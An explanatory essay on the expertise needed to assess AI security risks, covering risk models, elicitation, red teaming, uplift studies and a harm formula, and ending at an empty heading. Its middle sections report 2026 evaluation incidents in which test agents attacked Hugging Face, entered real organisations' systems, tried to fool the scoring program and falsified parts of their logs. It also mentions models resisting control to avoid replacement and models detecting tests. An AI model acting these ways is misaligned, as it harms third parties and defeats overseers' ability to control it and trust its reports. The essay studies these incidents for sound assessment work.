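# What expertise is needed to assess the security risks of AI systems, and whether a computer science background suffices

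## What does a security risk assessment of an AI system involve?

A security risk assessment of an AI system is a judgment of how likely and how severe harm is from attacks on the system, misuse of it, or the system's own actions. Developers make these assessments before they release a model, and government institutes and independent testing firms make some of their own. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), the assessments determine whether a developer can deploy a system that cost billions of dollars.

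Most of the systems in question are built around a large language model. The model is a vast set of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts during training until the model's output fits the training data. Ordinary software surrounds it: a chat window, filters that screen requests and, in the case of an AI agent, tools that let the model read email, browse the web or run commands on a computer. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, explains why such systems are hard to assess. Ordinary software is largely predictable because programmers write the rules it follows, but nobody writes the rules of a trained model, and even its designers cannot reliably predict how it will respond to a new input. Assessors therefore have to test the system and infer from the results what might happen in real use.

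### Three kinds of risk

Some attacks target the AI system. An intruder who copies a model's weights from the developer's servers can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. An attacker can also tamper with the training data, which practitioners call data poisoning. For example, someone who controls a website that the developer takes data from can plant material there that degrades the model or gives it a dangerous ability.

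Misuse occurs when a user uses a system to cause harm while it works much as its makers intended. Anthropic reported that someone had misused its Claude model for a largely automated set of cyberattacks in 2025. The other standard example is using a system for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

An AI system can also cause harm without an outside attacker or a malicious user. For instance, an agent that a developer runs on its own computers might try to copy its weights out of the network. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) call for threat models of AI systems that attack the computers that host them. Their agenda, *AI Security Priorities*, comes from researchers at RAND, the security firm Irregular and other organisations. Some of these researchers disclose that they work for firms that sell the kind of services they recommend. There is also some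 evidence from tests. The Singapore AI Safety Institute cites studies in which models worked against their operators' control, in one case to avoid replacement.

Writers differ on how much of this to call security. *Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024), written at the software company Red Hat, uses "AI security" to mean protecting the system against intruders and attacks, and puts harm that the system does to users or society under "AI safety". Rescorla distinguishes the two by intent, using safety for cases where nobody means harm and security for cases where someone feeds the system malicious input, but concedes that the line blurs. The definition affects who is needed. Under Red Hat's, the people involved are mainly cybersecurity experts, AI developers and the organisations that deploy the systems, so the expertise is nearly all in computing. If security also covers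 a user who wants help with a pathogen, the harm lies in a field where most computer scientists have never worked.

### The skills in question

The term "computer science background" covers three skills relevant to assessing AI security, and people who have one often lack the others. Machine learning involves training models and improving their performance. Software engineering involves building and running the programs around a model. Cybersecurity involves defending computers and networks against intruders, which requires skill at breaking into them. Adversarial machine learning draws on both machine learning and cybersecurity to study attacks that exploit how a model learns or responds, and defences against those attacks.

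Domain expertise is working knowledge of the field in which harm would occur, such as virology, nuclear weapons or power grids. For one large class of risk the two categories overlap. If the feared harm is a cyberattack, then cybersecurity is the domain expertise, or a good part of it, and an assessor with that training is at home in both halves of the problem. (This is worth keeping in mind when reading the literature, because much of the detailed work on AI risk assessment takes its examples from cyberattacks.)

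### The steps of an assessment

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it commit to a procedure, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, for assessing each serious risk, including several that the Code specifies for every signatory. They write scenarios, test the model, model the risk, estimate its probability and severity, and decide whether it is acceptable. These steps may overlap, and developers start again if they find a risk unacceptable.

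A security risk assessment starts with a risk model, a step-by-step account of how an AI model could contribute to a particular harm. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this for cyberattacks in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They list possible attackers, targets and methods. Their example lists yield 560 combinations, which they narrow down by looking at what has happened before and what is plausible (hobbyist hackers, for example, don't usually attack well-guarded defence targets). They then split each remaining scenario into steps, such as getting into a network and running malicious code there, until an expert can put a number on each one. If the steps are too narrow, the estimates can leave out routes that real attackers find but nobody wrote down. An expert judging a broader step will often allow for those routes without listing them.

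Writing such a chain requires knowing how the harm comes about. For ransomware, that means knowing cybersecurity and something about how criminal groups make money. For a pathogen, it means knowing microbiology and having a practical sense of what goes wrong in the lab. Machine learning knowledge is needed to judge which links a model could strengthen. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 22 experts, notes that cybersecurity has a shared catalogue of attackers' steps, called MITRE ATT&CK, and that no equivalent exists for CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation or loss of control. An assessor from computing therefore has no such catalogue to consult for a biological attack.

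Testers next measure what the model can do. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks, take the fewest resources. A low score may only mean that the testers used the model badly, so they also work on elicitation, the technical work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. They may give the model tools, or test a version that the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. This work requires machine learning and a good deal of software engineering, and it has become harder because some models now detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour. Apollo Research, an external evaluator (an organisation outside the developer that tests its models), had this problem with Anthropic's Claude 4.6. The model's output flagged a possible test so often that Apollo did not regard its own results as reliable evidence of the model's alignment, meaning whether its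 aims match those its makers intended.

Even when testers are good at drawing out a model's abilities, a benchmark shows only that an ability exists. Jackson and colleagues stress that it does not show how likely anyone is to use that ability or what would follow. A measure closer to the harm is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources alone. In an uplift study, researchers give the model to one group of participants, withhold it from another, and compare the results. It takes domain expertise to choose a task that stands in for the real crime and to recognise a good attempt at it. Because the study is an experiment on human beings, it also needs people who know how to recruit participants and how many are enough.

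Safeguards restrict access to the model's abilities. They include training the model to refuse requests, filters, account monitoring, and protection of the weights against theft. Assessors test these safeguards by red teaming, which means playing the part of an attacker. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice from a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with red pieces for the enemy, through Cold War simulations to the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency used red teams to test its classified systems.

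AI safeguards have not done well against red teaming. In one large competition in 2025, entrants found more than 60,000 exploits against the safeguards of 19 systems in commercial use. A red team that finds nothing has shown only that its own attempts failed, so the Singapore AI Safety Institute treats the worst behaviour a test uncovers as a lower bound on the worst the system could do. All three computing skills are useful in this step. Adversarial machine learning helps a tester get past a model's refusals, software engineering helps in finding flaws in the tools an agent uses, and cybersecurity is needed to judge whether an intruder could reach the weights. There is much less to test in an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights and strip out the safeguards.

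The assessors then estimate likelihood and severity. Signatories of the Code may express the result as a word such as "moderate", as a cell in a grid of probability against impact, or as a range of percentages and euros. Records of past events are rarely enough to make these estimates, because the catastrophes at issue have not happened. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) lists structured expert judgment as the tool for estimating probabilities when data are missing. This is usually called "expert elicitation" and is unrelated to eliciting a model's abilities. In the version that Murray and colleagues use, each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a degree of confidence in that range. The group then discusses the figures, and each expert revises their own. One risk model can take up to a month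 of part-time work from people who know both AI and the field of harm, and such people are scarce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one framework, built around "High" and "Critical" levels of capability, gives minimal detail on how the developer determines probability and severity.

The last step is to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Under the Code, developers set measurable tiers in advance, defined chiefly by what a model can do, and add a safety margin in case the tests missed something or someone gets round the safeguards. If a model's risk is unacceptable, they hold it back, restrict it or strengthen its protections, and assess it again. Engineers can check whether a system meets a limit, but setting the limit means deciding how much danger the public should bear, and for what benefit, which is a matter for policy, law and economics. Murray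 and colleagues give the example of US aviation rules, under which a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Hardly anyone has yet set such a number for AI.

### A formula for the added harm

For misuse, the estimate comes down to a short multiplication:

added yearly harm = attempts per year × rise in success rate × loss per success

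This calculation simplifies the one used by Murray and colleagues, who multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that criminals attempt a certain kind of attack 20 times a year, that 5% of attempts succeed without AI and 15% with it, and that each success costs $10 million. AI raises the success rate by 10 percentage points, so the added harm is 20 × 0.10 × $10 million, or $20 million a year. The other two rows of the table each change one input.

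| Attempts per year | Success rate without and with AI | Loss per success | Added yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% → 15% | $10 million | $20 million |
| 4 | 5% → 15% | $10 million | $4 million |
| 20 | 5% → 6% | $10 million | $2 million |

When factors are multiplied, an error in any one of them makes the result wrong by the same proportion. An assessor who assumes 20 attempts when there are 4 overstates the harm fivefold, no matter how good the tests of the model were.

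Estimating the factors takes people from different fields. Testing a model can't show how many people want to commit a crime, so estimates of the number of attempts would come from police, intelligence services, criminologists and the security analysts who track hacking groups. The loss per success depends on the victim. An insurer may know it for ransomware and a power engineer for a blackout, while estimating it for a disease outbreak would take an epidemiologist. The rise in the success rate is the factor closest to the model, and the people who test models can supply part of that estimate.

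Testing the model can supply only part of the estimate, because an attack succeeds only if each of several steps does. Suppose the 5% chance of success is the product of three probabilities: a 25% chance of getting into the victim's network, a 40% chance of staying unnoticed once inside, and a 50% chance that the victim pays. If the AI model raises the chance of getting in to 75%, the chance of success becomes 15%, as in the first row. A laboratory test could measure that 75% carefully. But the 40% depends on how well companies watch their networks, and the 50% on how their managers behave under threat, so a better test of the model would not improve either estimate. If the true chance of staying unnoticed is 8%, the model raises the chance of success from 1% to 3%, and the added harm falls from $20 million to $4 million even though the model's ability is unchanged.

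Even the 75% assumes that the model's users are skilled. Real criminals might ask it the wrong questions, or a safeguard might stop most of them, so that their chance of getting in rises only from 25% to 30%. Overall success is then 6% (third row). This example illustrates Jackson and colleagues' remark that model capabilities are "risk sources, not risks in themselves".

The formula holds the number of attempts and the loss from each success fixed, but AI may attract new attackers, let each attacker make more attempts and increase the damage from each success. If attempts in the first row also doubled to 40, yearly harm would rise from $10 million without AI to $60 million with it, an increase of $50 million instead of $20 million. The result is also an average, so it is a poor guide to an event that may happen once in a century and kill a great many people. Murray and colleagues would model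 such extremes separately. For the risk that humans lose control of an AI system, there is no rate without AI to use as a baseline.

### Two views of whose task it is

One view is that assessment is a technical task on which people from other fields advise. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, argue along these lines that AI red teaming is a specialised branch of cybersecurity. They reason that an AI system is one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software, and that an attacker will go for the weakest point in any layer. Cybersecurity already has rules for conducting tests, methods for modelling attackers and channels for reporting flaws, and it has adapted to the internet, cloud services and connected devices. In their view, its teams need more knowledge of AI, which they can get by merging with the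 people who red-team models. When a test extends to harms outside computing, they think the team should consult relevant experts, such as psychologists or sociologists for harm to users' minds and chemists or virologists for weapons. Sidhpurwala and colleagues likewise describe AI security, in their narrower sense, as work for people trained in adversarial machine learning, cryptography, network security and access control.

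On the other view, assessment requires expertise from several fields, including computing. The workshop that Jackson and colleagues report on started from the premise that AI risk modelling cannot be treated as "a purely technical exercise". Its participants found domain expertise indispensable, above all for judging uplift and impact, and wanted it combined with an understanding of how AI changes the way an operation runs. Because different people often hold these two kinds of knowledge, the participants saw consequences for how teams are put together. Majumdar and colleagues also ask for mixed teams in red teaming, with technical staff covering the model's vulnerabilities, policy experts covering conflicts with regulation, ethicists covering questions of value, and domain specialists covering real-world consequences. A practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025), a study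 of red teaming inside organisations, wanted experts from different domains to write the test problems themselves, including the first examples from which automated tools would learn. In this arrangement specialists help decide what the team tests, whereas in the Carnegie Mellon proposal a cybersecurity team calls them in once its goals reach into their field.

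## How far do machine learning and cybersecurity skills reach?

Much of an assessment requires programming. A virologist who types questions into a chat window learns only how the finished product responds to a virologist's questions. Finding out what the underlying model can do requires elicitation, which is programmers' work. This is a practical argument for putting computer scientists in charge. It has become stronger now that developers test agents as well as chatbots, because testing an agent involves running a capable program inside a computer network, and the people who build the network can make mistakes.

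Several tests of this kind went wrong in the summer of 2026. The reports on them are probably the best evidence of what computing skills contribute, because they describe specific faults that someone with the right training could have caught.

### Tests that reached real systems

Testers often use a capture-the-flag exercise to measure how well a model can hack. They hide a piece of data, the flag, on a target machine, and an agent has to break in and retrieve it. The target normally sits on a sealed network, or sandbox. Testers switch off the filters that would block hacking in the public product to see what the model can do. This leaves the sandbox as the main barrier between the agent and other people's computers.

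In July 2026 OpenAI ran a test of this kind with tens of thousands of agents, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an external evaluator. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI going through the records. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from one another, but they all downloaded software through the same internal package store, which did not hide one user's activity from another. About 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. An estimated 30–40% of the benchmark's targets could not be solved by the permitted route, and agents stuck on these looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. They attacked Hugging Face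 mainly to try to learn how that program worked.

The news prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs and describes three incidents in which a Claude model entered a real organisation's systems. The sandboxes came from Irregular, the security firm that also helped write Gekker and colleagues' research agenda. The prompts told the model that it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the model did have access, and neither noticed until the July review. The prompts also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag, and in one exercise the fictional target had the same name as a real business.

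The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in the same month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber exercise took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had accepted the risk with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. Three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine and stopped all the runs within an hour.

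All the faults in these cases lie within computing. The table sets each one beside the skills most likely to catch it. (The last column is an inference from how the organisations describe the faults.)

| Who ran the test | Fault | Skills most likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents in separate sandboxes shared one package store | Infrastructure engineering, cybersecurity |
| OpenAI | Many tasks had no permitted solution | Hacking, machine learning |
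| Anthropic with Irregular | Sandboxes had internet access that the prompts denied | Network security |
| Anthropic with Irregular | Prompts set no limits on targets | Penetration testing |
| AISI | Internet access stayed open as models became more capable | Machine learning, cybersecurity |
| AISI | No purpose-built monitor watched the agents during the runs | Security monitoring |

Preventing several of these faults required no deep knowledge of AI. Someone who tried to open an outside web page from inside Anthropic's sandbox would probably have found the problem straight away. Setting limits on targets is routine in penetration testing, where testers break into a client's systems with permission. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks organisations that test its models without the usual cyber safeguards to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox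 is sealed, state which systems are in and out of scope, and run a live monitor that can end the exercise.

Recognising other faults required knowledge of both hacking and model training. It takes an experienced hacker to establish that nobody can exploit a given flaw, and METR notes that even this is not always easy. But a hacker may see an impossible task as a minor nuisance, since a human contestant would give up and complain to the organisers. Someone who trains models is more likely to know that an agent may keep going and start to cheat. Anthropic now wants testers to confirm that every task is solvable in principle. It also wants them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). Such claims can be false, and in the July incidents a false one gave the model a reason to treat real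 systems as part of the exercise.

AISI's decision about internet access also required more than expertise in either field alone. Any security specialist would see an open connection as a risk, but the size of that risk depends on how far a new model will go to finish a task, which someone has to measure again for each generation.

Testers also need some statistics, at least to decide how many runs to do. Agents overstepped in about 8% of AISI's runs. If each run had the same independent 8% chance of overstepping, a tester who stopped after 10 runs would have a 43% chance of seeing none, and it would take 36 runs to bring that chance below 5%. The real runs weren't identical, because they covered seven models, and they weren't independent, because some agents picked up accounts and files that earlier agents had left behind. Allowing for complications like these also takes statistical expertise.

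### Reading the logs

After an incident, investigators have to work out what the agents did and why. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. Its three investigators had only six days, so they gave most of the reading to other AI agents, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing credits. The agents doing the reading made mistakes that took a while to surface. One left out a large amount of data when drawing a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose logs they were reading, and even described a plainly malicious act in neutral terms.

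The investigators checked this work where they could. They looked for the action that had produced each of 100 randomly chosen messages, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant message activity. They tested their method for reconstructing the times of individual actions against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved for them. They also found that agents had falsified parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts, so that the log showed one command when the agent had run another. The cases they found were small, obvious experiments, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. An assessor without a computing background who received the same files would have had to trust either the logs or an AI system's summary of them, and both were wrong in places.

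Working out the cause was harder still, and Anthropic got it wrong at first. In July the company described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the model, because Claude's written reasoning kept returning to the idea that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic withdrew that judgment in September, after its researchers edited the evidence in the transcript and reran Claude Mythos 5 from various points. Clearer evidence that the surroundings were real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to read them as coming from real systems. The researchers concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and that it was reckless in pursuit of its task.

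The difference matters for a risk assessment. If the cause is an open connection, closing it solves the problem. A tendency in the model may show up again in other settings, although Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. A good security engineer could have found the open connection, written it up and reasonably considered the matter closed. It took machine learning experiments to show that the model's own explanation of its behaviour was unreliable. (This is a company's account of its own product. METR has agreed to investigate the same incidents independently.)

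The same expertise helps in assessing models that suspect they are being tested. Anthropic's researchers rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation and tried newer models in it. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of attempts, against about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. It is therefore unclear what they would do on a real network, which someone who read only the percentages would miss. Anthropic is cautious about generalising from the result.

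Even finding the incidents required large-scale data analysis. The automated search in July missed a batch of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used a simple filter to pick out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and had Claude review those. The wider search found no other cases as serious as the four.

### Two fields that know little about each other

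None of this work required a biologist or a criminologist, so the case for computing backgrounds is strong for this part of an assessment. That doesn't mean any computer scientist could do it. OpenAI and Anthropic employ many computer scientists, yet the faults still occurred. Some arose where two computing specialties meet, and studies from before the current generation of models suggest that specialists in each knew little about the other's work.

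*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports on interviews at 28 organisations with the developer in charge of building machine learning models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. Only five organisations had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their systems. (The paper's introduction gives this as 25 out of 28.) Many security analysts wrongly assumed that the popular machine learning libraries already had protection against adversarial attacks, though this would be a sensible assumption about ordinary software from a large company. These organisations ought to have been better prepared than most, since 22 were in security-sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare and government, including ten in cybersecurity itself.

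The developers also had gaps in their knowledge. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, interviewed 15 people at European start-ups and had them draw the systems they worked on. Of the 14 who completed a questionnaire, 12 had taken lectures or seminars in machine learning and about half had done so in security. Nine had doctorates. They still knew few attacks on models well, and they often confused these attacks with ordinary security problems, for example by moving from inputs that fool a model to cryptographic keys in the same sentence.

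On one point these practitioners were ahead of the academics. Most research on adversarial machine learning looked at a single model in isolation, while the interviewees thought about the whole workflow around it, and most of the faults in the 2026 tests turned up around the model. (The study covers only small firms. Two multinationals declined to take part after internal risk assessments.)

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed a larger sample of 139 practitioners with an anonymous questionnaire for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022). Of these, 82% said they were knowledgeable about machine learning, 34.5% about security and 28.7% about adversarial machine learning. Only 17.3% claimed all three. Little more than a third of the people who knew machine learning also knew security. The true figures may well be lower, since some of the nine people who declined after seeing the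 questionnaire felt they didn't know enough.

Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 people for a 2023 study whose title begins "Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy". One of its main findings was a lack of exposure to adversarial machine learning and its tools, according to *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026).

These studies are partly out of date. More than half of the practitioners in the 2022 survey worked with supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples to do tasks such as sorting images or flagging fraud. Few of them were probably thinking about agents that run for hours on a network, so 17.3% is not a reliable figure for today. Newer work has not replaced that figure. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) still describes practitioners' awareness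 as generally low, but cites earlier studies for this. It adds that most research into attacks concerns inputs that fool a finished model, whereas practitioners worry most about poisoned training data and stolen models. Even practitioners who know about the threats have trouble evaluating the security of their own systems, which is the skill an assessor most needs.

### Does a security background make people more alert?

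Kakkad and colleagues also concluded from their own survey that people with a cybersecurity background are more concerned about attacks on machine learning, and that a machine learning background makes no such difference. The evidence for this is very weak, but if it were true, it would be a reason to prefer security people as assessors.

Kakkad and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals recruited at a conference for women in cybersecurity and through a university alumni board. They looked for links between people's backgrounds and their answers using Fisher's exact test, which is suited to small samples. The test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a pattern at least as unusual as the observed one if there were no link. The p-values for security experience (0.017) and security education (0.035) were below 0.05, the conventional threshold for evidence of a link, while those for machine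 learning experience (0.101) and education (0.056) were above it.

Even taken at face value, these figures are unconvincing. The main table covers six comparisons, and the more comparisons researchers make, the more likely it is that one will appear significant by chance. A standard correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.008 here, and neither security result meets that threshold.

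A larger problem, shown in the paper's appendix, is that the researchers calculated only the probability of getting the exact set of answers they got in each comparison. A p-value also has to include the probability of every other possible set that is no more likely. The right-hand column below gives the results with those probabilities added, using the counts from the appendix.

| Background | Published figure | Full test on the same counts |
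|---|---|---|
| Security experience | 0.017 | 0.80 |
| Security education | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| Machine learning experience | 0.101 | 1.00 |
| Machine learning education | 0.056 | 0.07 |
| Privacy experience | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Privacy education | 0.001 | 0.73 |

None of the six is significant even at the usual 0.05 threshold. The strongest published figure, 0.001 for privacy education, also contains an arithmetic error, because the formula printed beside it gives 0.18.

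The answers also don't fit the conclusion. According to the appendix, the tables record how relevant people thought security was to machine learning, which is not quite the same as how concerned they were. One of the seven people with a security education chose "extremely relevant", compared with three of the five without one. Three of the four people with a machine learning education chose it, compared with one of the other eight. This assumes that the appendix has mislabelled one table, whose figure matches the machine learning entry in the main text. A sample of 12 people is too small for a pattern in either direction to mean much.

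Grosse and colleagues have better evidence on a related question. In their much larger sample, people who had some knowledge of machine learning security rated individual attacks as more concerning. But an assessor has to judge risk accurately, and someone who worries about every textbook attack may overstate the risk as badly as someone who has never heard of these attacks understates it.

A second study by Kakkad and colleagues comes a little closer to measuring skill. They gave two exercises to 15 students, ten of whom specialised in information security and two in AI. In the easier one, 12 students successfully taught a small model to sort sentences into categories. In the harder one, none managed to corrupt the data that a fictional bakery's chatbot learned from so that it would get orders wrong. The time limit was 15 minutes, which only about half of the students thought was enough,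 so the failure is weak evidence that they lacked the skill. Nearly all of them had done hacking exercises before. Nine had learned cryptography from them, but only one had learned anything about adversarial machine learning, which suggests that the usual training for young hackers barely covers attacks on models.

### The people who do red teaming now

Recent studies describe who tests AI systems, but interviews cannot show how well the interviewees do it. (Getting them to talk is hard enough. Gekker and colleagues invited 30 senior people for initial interviews about AI security and ended up with five.)

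*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on interviews with 22 practitioners. Their specialties include machine learning, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results), AI safety and security, and several were still students. The 17 people interviewed for *Organization Matters*, all in China, had a wider range of jobs. They included in-house and outsourced red teamers, engineers who did red teaming among other tasks, product managers, university researchers and one expert on risk and crisis management. Being a "red teamer" is therefore not much of a qualification, since the term can mean a doctoral student who designs automated attacks or a contractor who types in hostile questions.

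It is debatable which computing skill matters most. One of the eight lessons in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by a team at Microsoft, is that "You don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system". A gradient shows how small changes to an input would alter a model's output, and many academic attacks depend on calculating it. If simpler attacks work, an experienced hacker may be more useful on a red team than a machine learning researcher, which supports the Carnegie Mellon view of AI red teaming as a branch of cybersecurity. But another of the lessons is that language models amplify existing security risks and introduce new ones, so a team that knows only the existing risks will miss something.

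People skilled in both machine learning and cybersecurity may still have large gaps in their knowledge. Majumdar and colleagues cite research finding that most red teamers employed by companies have limited proficiency in language, culture, history, law or ethics.

### Handing the job to the security team

In 2023, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and researchers from Stanford University reported on a workshop they held on attacks against machine learning. They start by treating AI security as part of cybersecurity, but argue that the work needs distinct expertise, so organisations should not simply reassign their existing security teams to it.

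A security department already knows how to protect the ordinary software and computers around a model, and building a separate AI team would waste that knowledge. But while a programmer can usually fix a flaw in conventional software by correcting the faulty code, there is no faulty line to correct when a model follows a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. Developers can retrain the model or put filters around it. Somebody then has to test it again, because the change may have only reduced the problem or may have caused a new one elsewhere, and judging whether the repair worked requires machine learning knowledge.

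The analysts who trusted their machine learning libraries in 2020 were applying a rule that had worked well for other software, and they had no reason to suspect it would fail. Carnegie Mellon's proposal to merge security teams with the people who red-team models would avoid this kind of mistake, as long as the merged team keeps enough machine learning specialists to object when a familiar rule doesn't apply.

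Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows another limit of reassigning staff. The company says it put much of its effort into security from April. About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security. They cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights and customer data, and set the company's computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. Anthropic says the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. During the same period, a partner was testing Claude in a sandbox with open internet access.

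## Which questions need specialists from outside computing?

Engineers who move into security work can help a company secure its networks, but judging whether a model's advice about a biological virus is correct takes someone who has worked with viruses. Most of the harms that developers worry about involve at least one judgment like this, where engineers can run the test but need a specialist to grade the answers.

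| Feared harm | What engineers can find out | What they cannot judge alone | Who can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical attack | What the model answers without its safeguards | Whether the answer is correct and useful | Virologists, microbiologists, chemists |
| Nuclear weapon | What the model answers without its safeguards | Whether the answer gives away sensitive information | Weapons specialists with security clearances |
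| Blackout | Whether an agent can break into a control computer | Whether the break-in would cut off the power | Power engineers |
| Mass persuasion | Whether people report a new opinion after a chat | Whether they later act on it | Psychologists, political scientists |
| Any deliberate attack | What a skilled user could do with the model | Whether a given group would try | Intelligence analysts, criminologists |

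### Biology and chemistry

A wrong answer about biology can read as well as a right one. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the report published with the model) describes exercises in which specialists worked through attack scenarios with the model. They found figures that were off by a factor of ten or more, and doses and yields that the model had guessed. Its first plans were too optimistic, and it understated practical obstacles until a user objected. Users who knew how to object caught more of the errors, and the others tended to build on them.

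Like the second group, an assessor with no background in biology could mistake a broken plan for a working one and overstate the danger, or overlook a useful answer because it looked unremarkable.

Subject knowledge also affects what testers get out of the model, so elicitation in biology is only partly a job for programmers. When Anthropic gave a similar task to its own STEM fellows, they found that they had to rely on their expertise to phrase questions that drew out useful information.

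Someone must also decide which score should cause alarm. In a trial of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, Anthropic asked people with doctorates to write a complete laboratory procedure for a difficult virus with the model's help. The consulting firm Deloitte designed the marking scheme, under which a procedure could contain up to 18 critical failures. Anthropic had earlier treated an average below 4.5 failures as an important warning sign. After consulting experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which it thought better reflected the obstacles people face when they try to carry out a written procedure.

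People using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, which put the model on the safe side of both the old and new thresholds. Its predecessor's average of 5.6 was fairly near the old threshold and far from the new one. The earlier group had four days for the task instead of three, which may explain some of the difference. The new threshold makes it easier to clear a model for release, and judging whether the change was justified requires laboratory experience.

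One specialist's assessment may not be enough. Two of the chemistry experts who tested Mythos 5.1 rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's. A third gave it 0 on a scale of 0 to 4, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search.

It is less clear how narrow the specialism has to be. Frontier Design Group, working with Anthropic, set five teams the defensive problem of protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Each team had both expertise in using language models and a biologist with a doctorate. Two teams had specialists in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists did notice a trade-off between resistance genes that the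 model had not flagged.

Five teams are too few to prove much. The generalists were also trained biologists, and independent domain experts did the grading. The exercise suggests that a good microbiologist with a strong model can stand in for a plant pathologist on some tasks, but it does not show that a programmer could.

### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill gained by practice that written instructions do not fully convey. A technician who has looked after cell cultures for years may notice that a batch is unhealthy before any measurement shows it, without being able to explain how. If dangerous biology depends heavily on such skill, a model that writes flawless instructions raises a beginner's chance of success much less than someone judging only the instructions would expect.

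Specialists disagree about how much protection this still gives. The experts Anthropic surveyed generally agreed that tacit knowledge is important, but some thought people overstate it as a barrier. Anthropic said it was unsure how important hands-on skill is compared with theoretical knowledge.

Tacit knowledge may be a strong barrier because laboratory work often fails for reasons nobody wrote down. A model trained mostly on text has little access to those reasons, and it can't observe a user's hands. The counterargument is that some knowledge is tacit only because nobody recorded it. A model can also answer follow-up questions at any hour, as an experienced colleague might. It can analyse a photograph of a failed experiment, and a determined group can practise.

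Test scores give some support to those who doubt the tacit-knowledge barrier. On a set of virology questions that include images and require picking every correct statement and no incorrect one, experts average 22.1%, while Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. But answering such questions is different from doing the work, and Anthropic concluded only that Opus 4.6 may lower certain tacit-knowledge barriers.

Watching people attempt practical work with a model's help would provide more direct evidence. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory began such evaluations with OpenAI in July 2024. People asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for help with standard tasks, such as keeping cells alive, separating a sample in a centrifuge and introducing foreign genetic material into an organism.

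These are routine tasks in biology, so researchers can study them without working on weapons. But a biologist then has to judge how well success at routine tasks predicts success at dangerous ones. Pannu and colleagues described the work while it was still under way and gave no results. GPT-4o is now several generations old, so any results would be weak evidence about current models. Anthropic has since funded longer-term studies of how laboratory skill and tacit knowledge affect the risk.

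### Nuclear secrets

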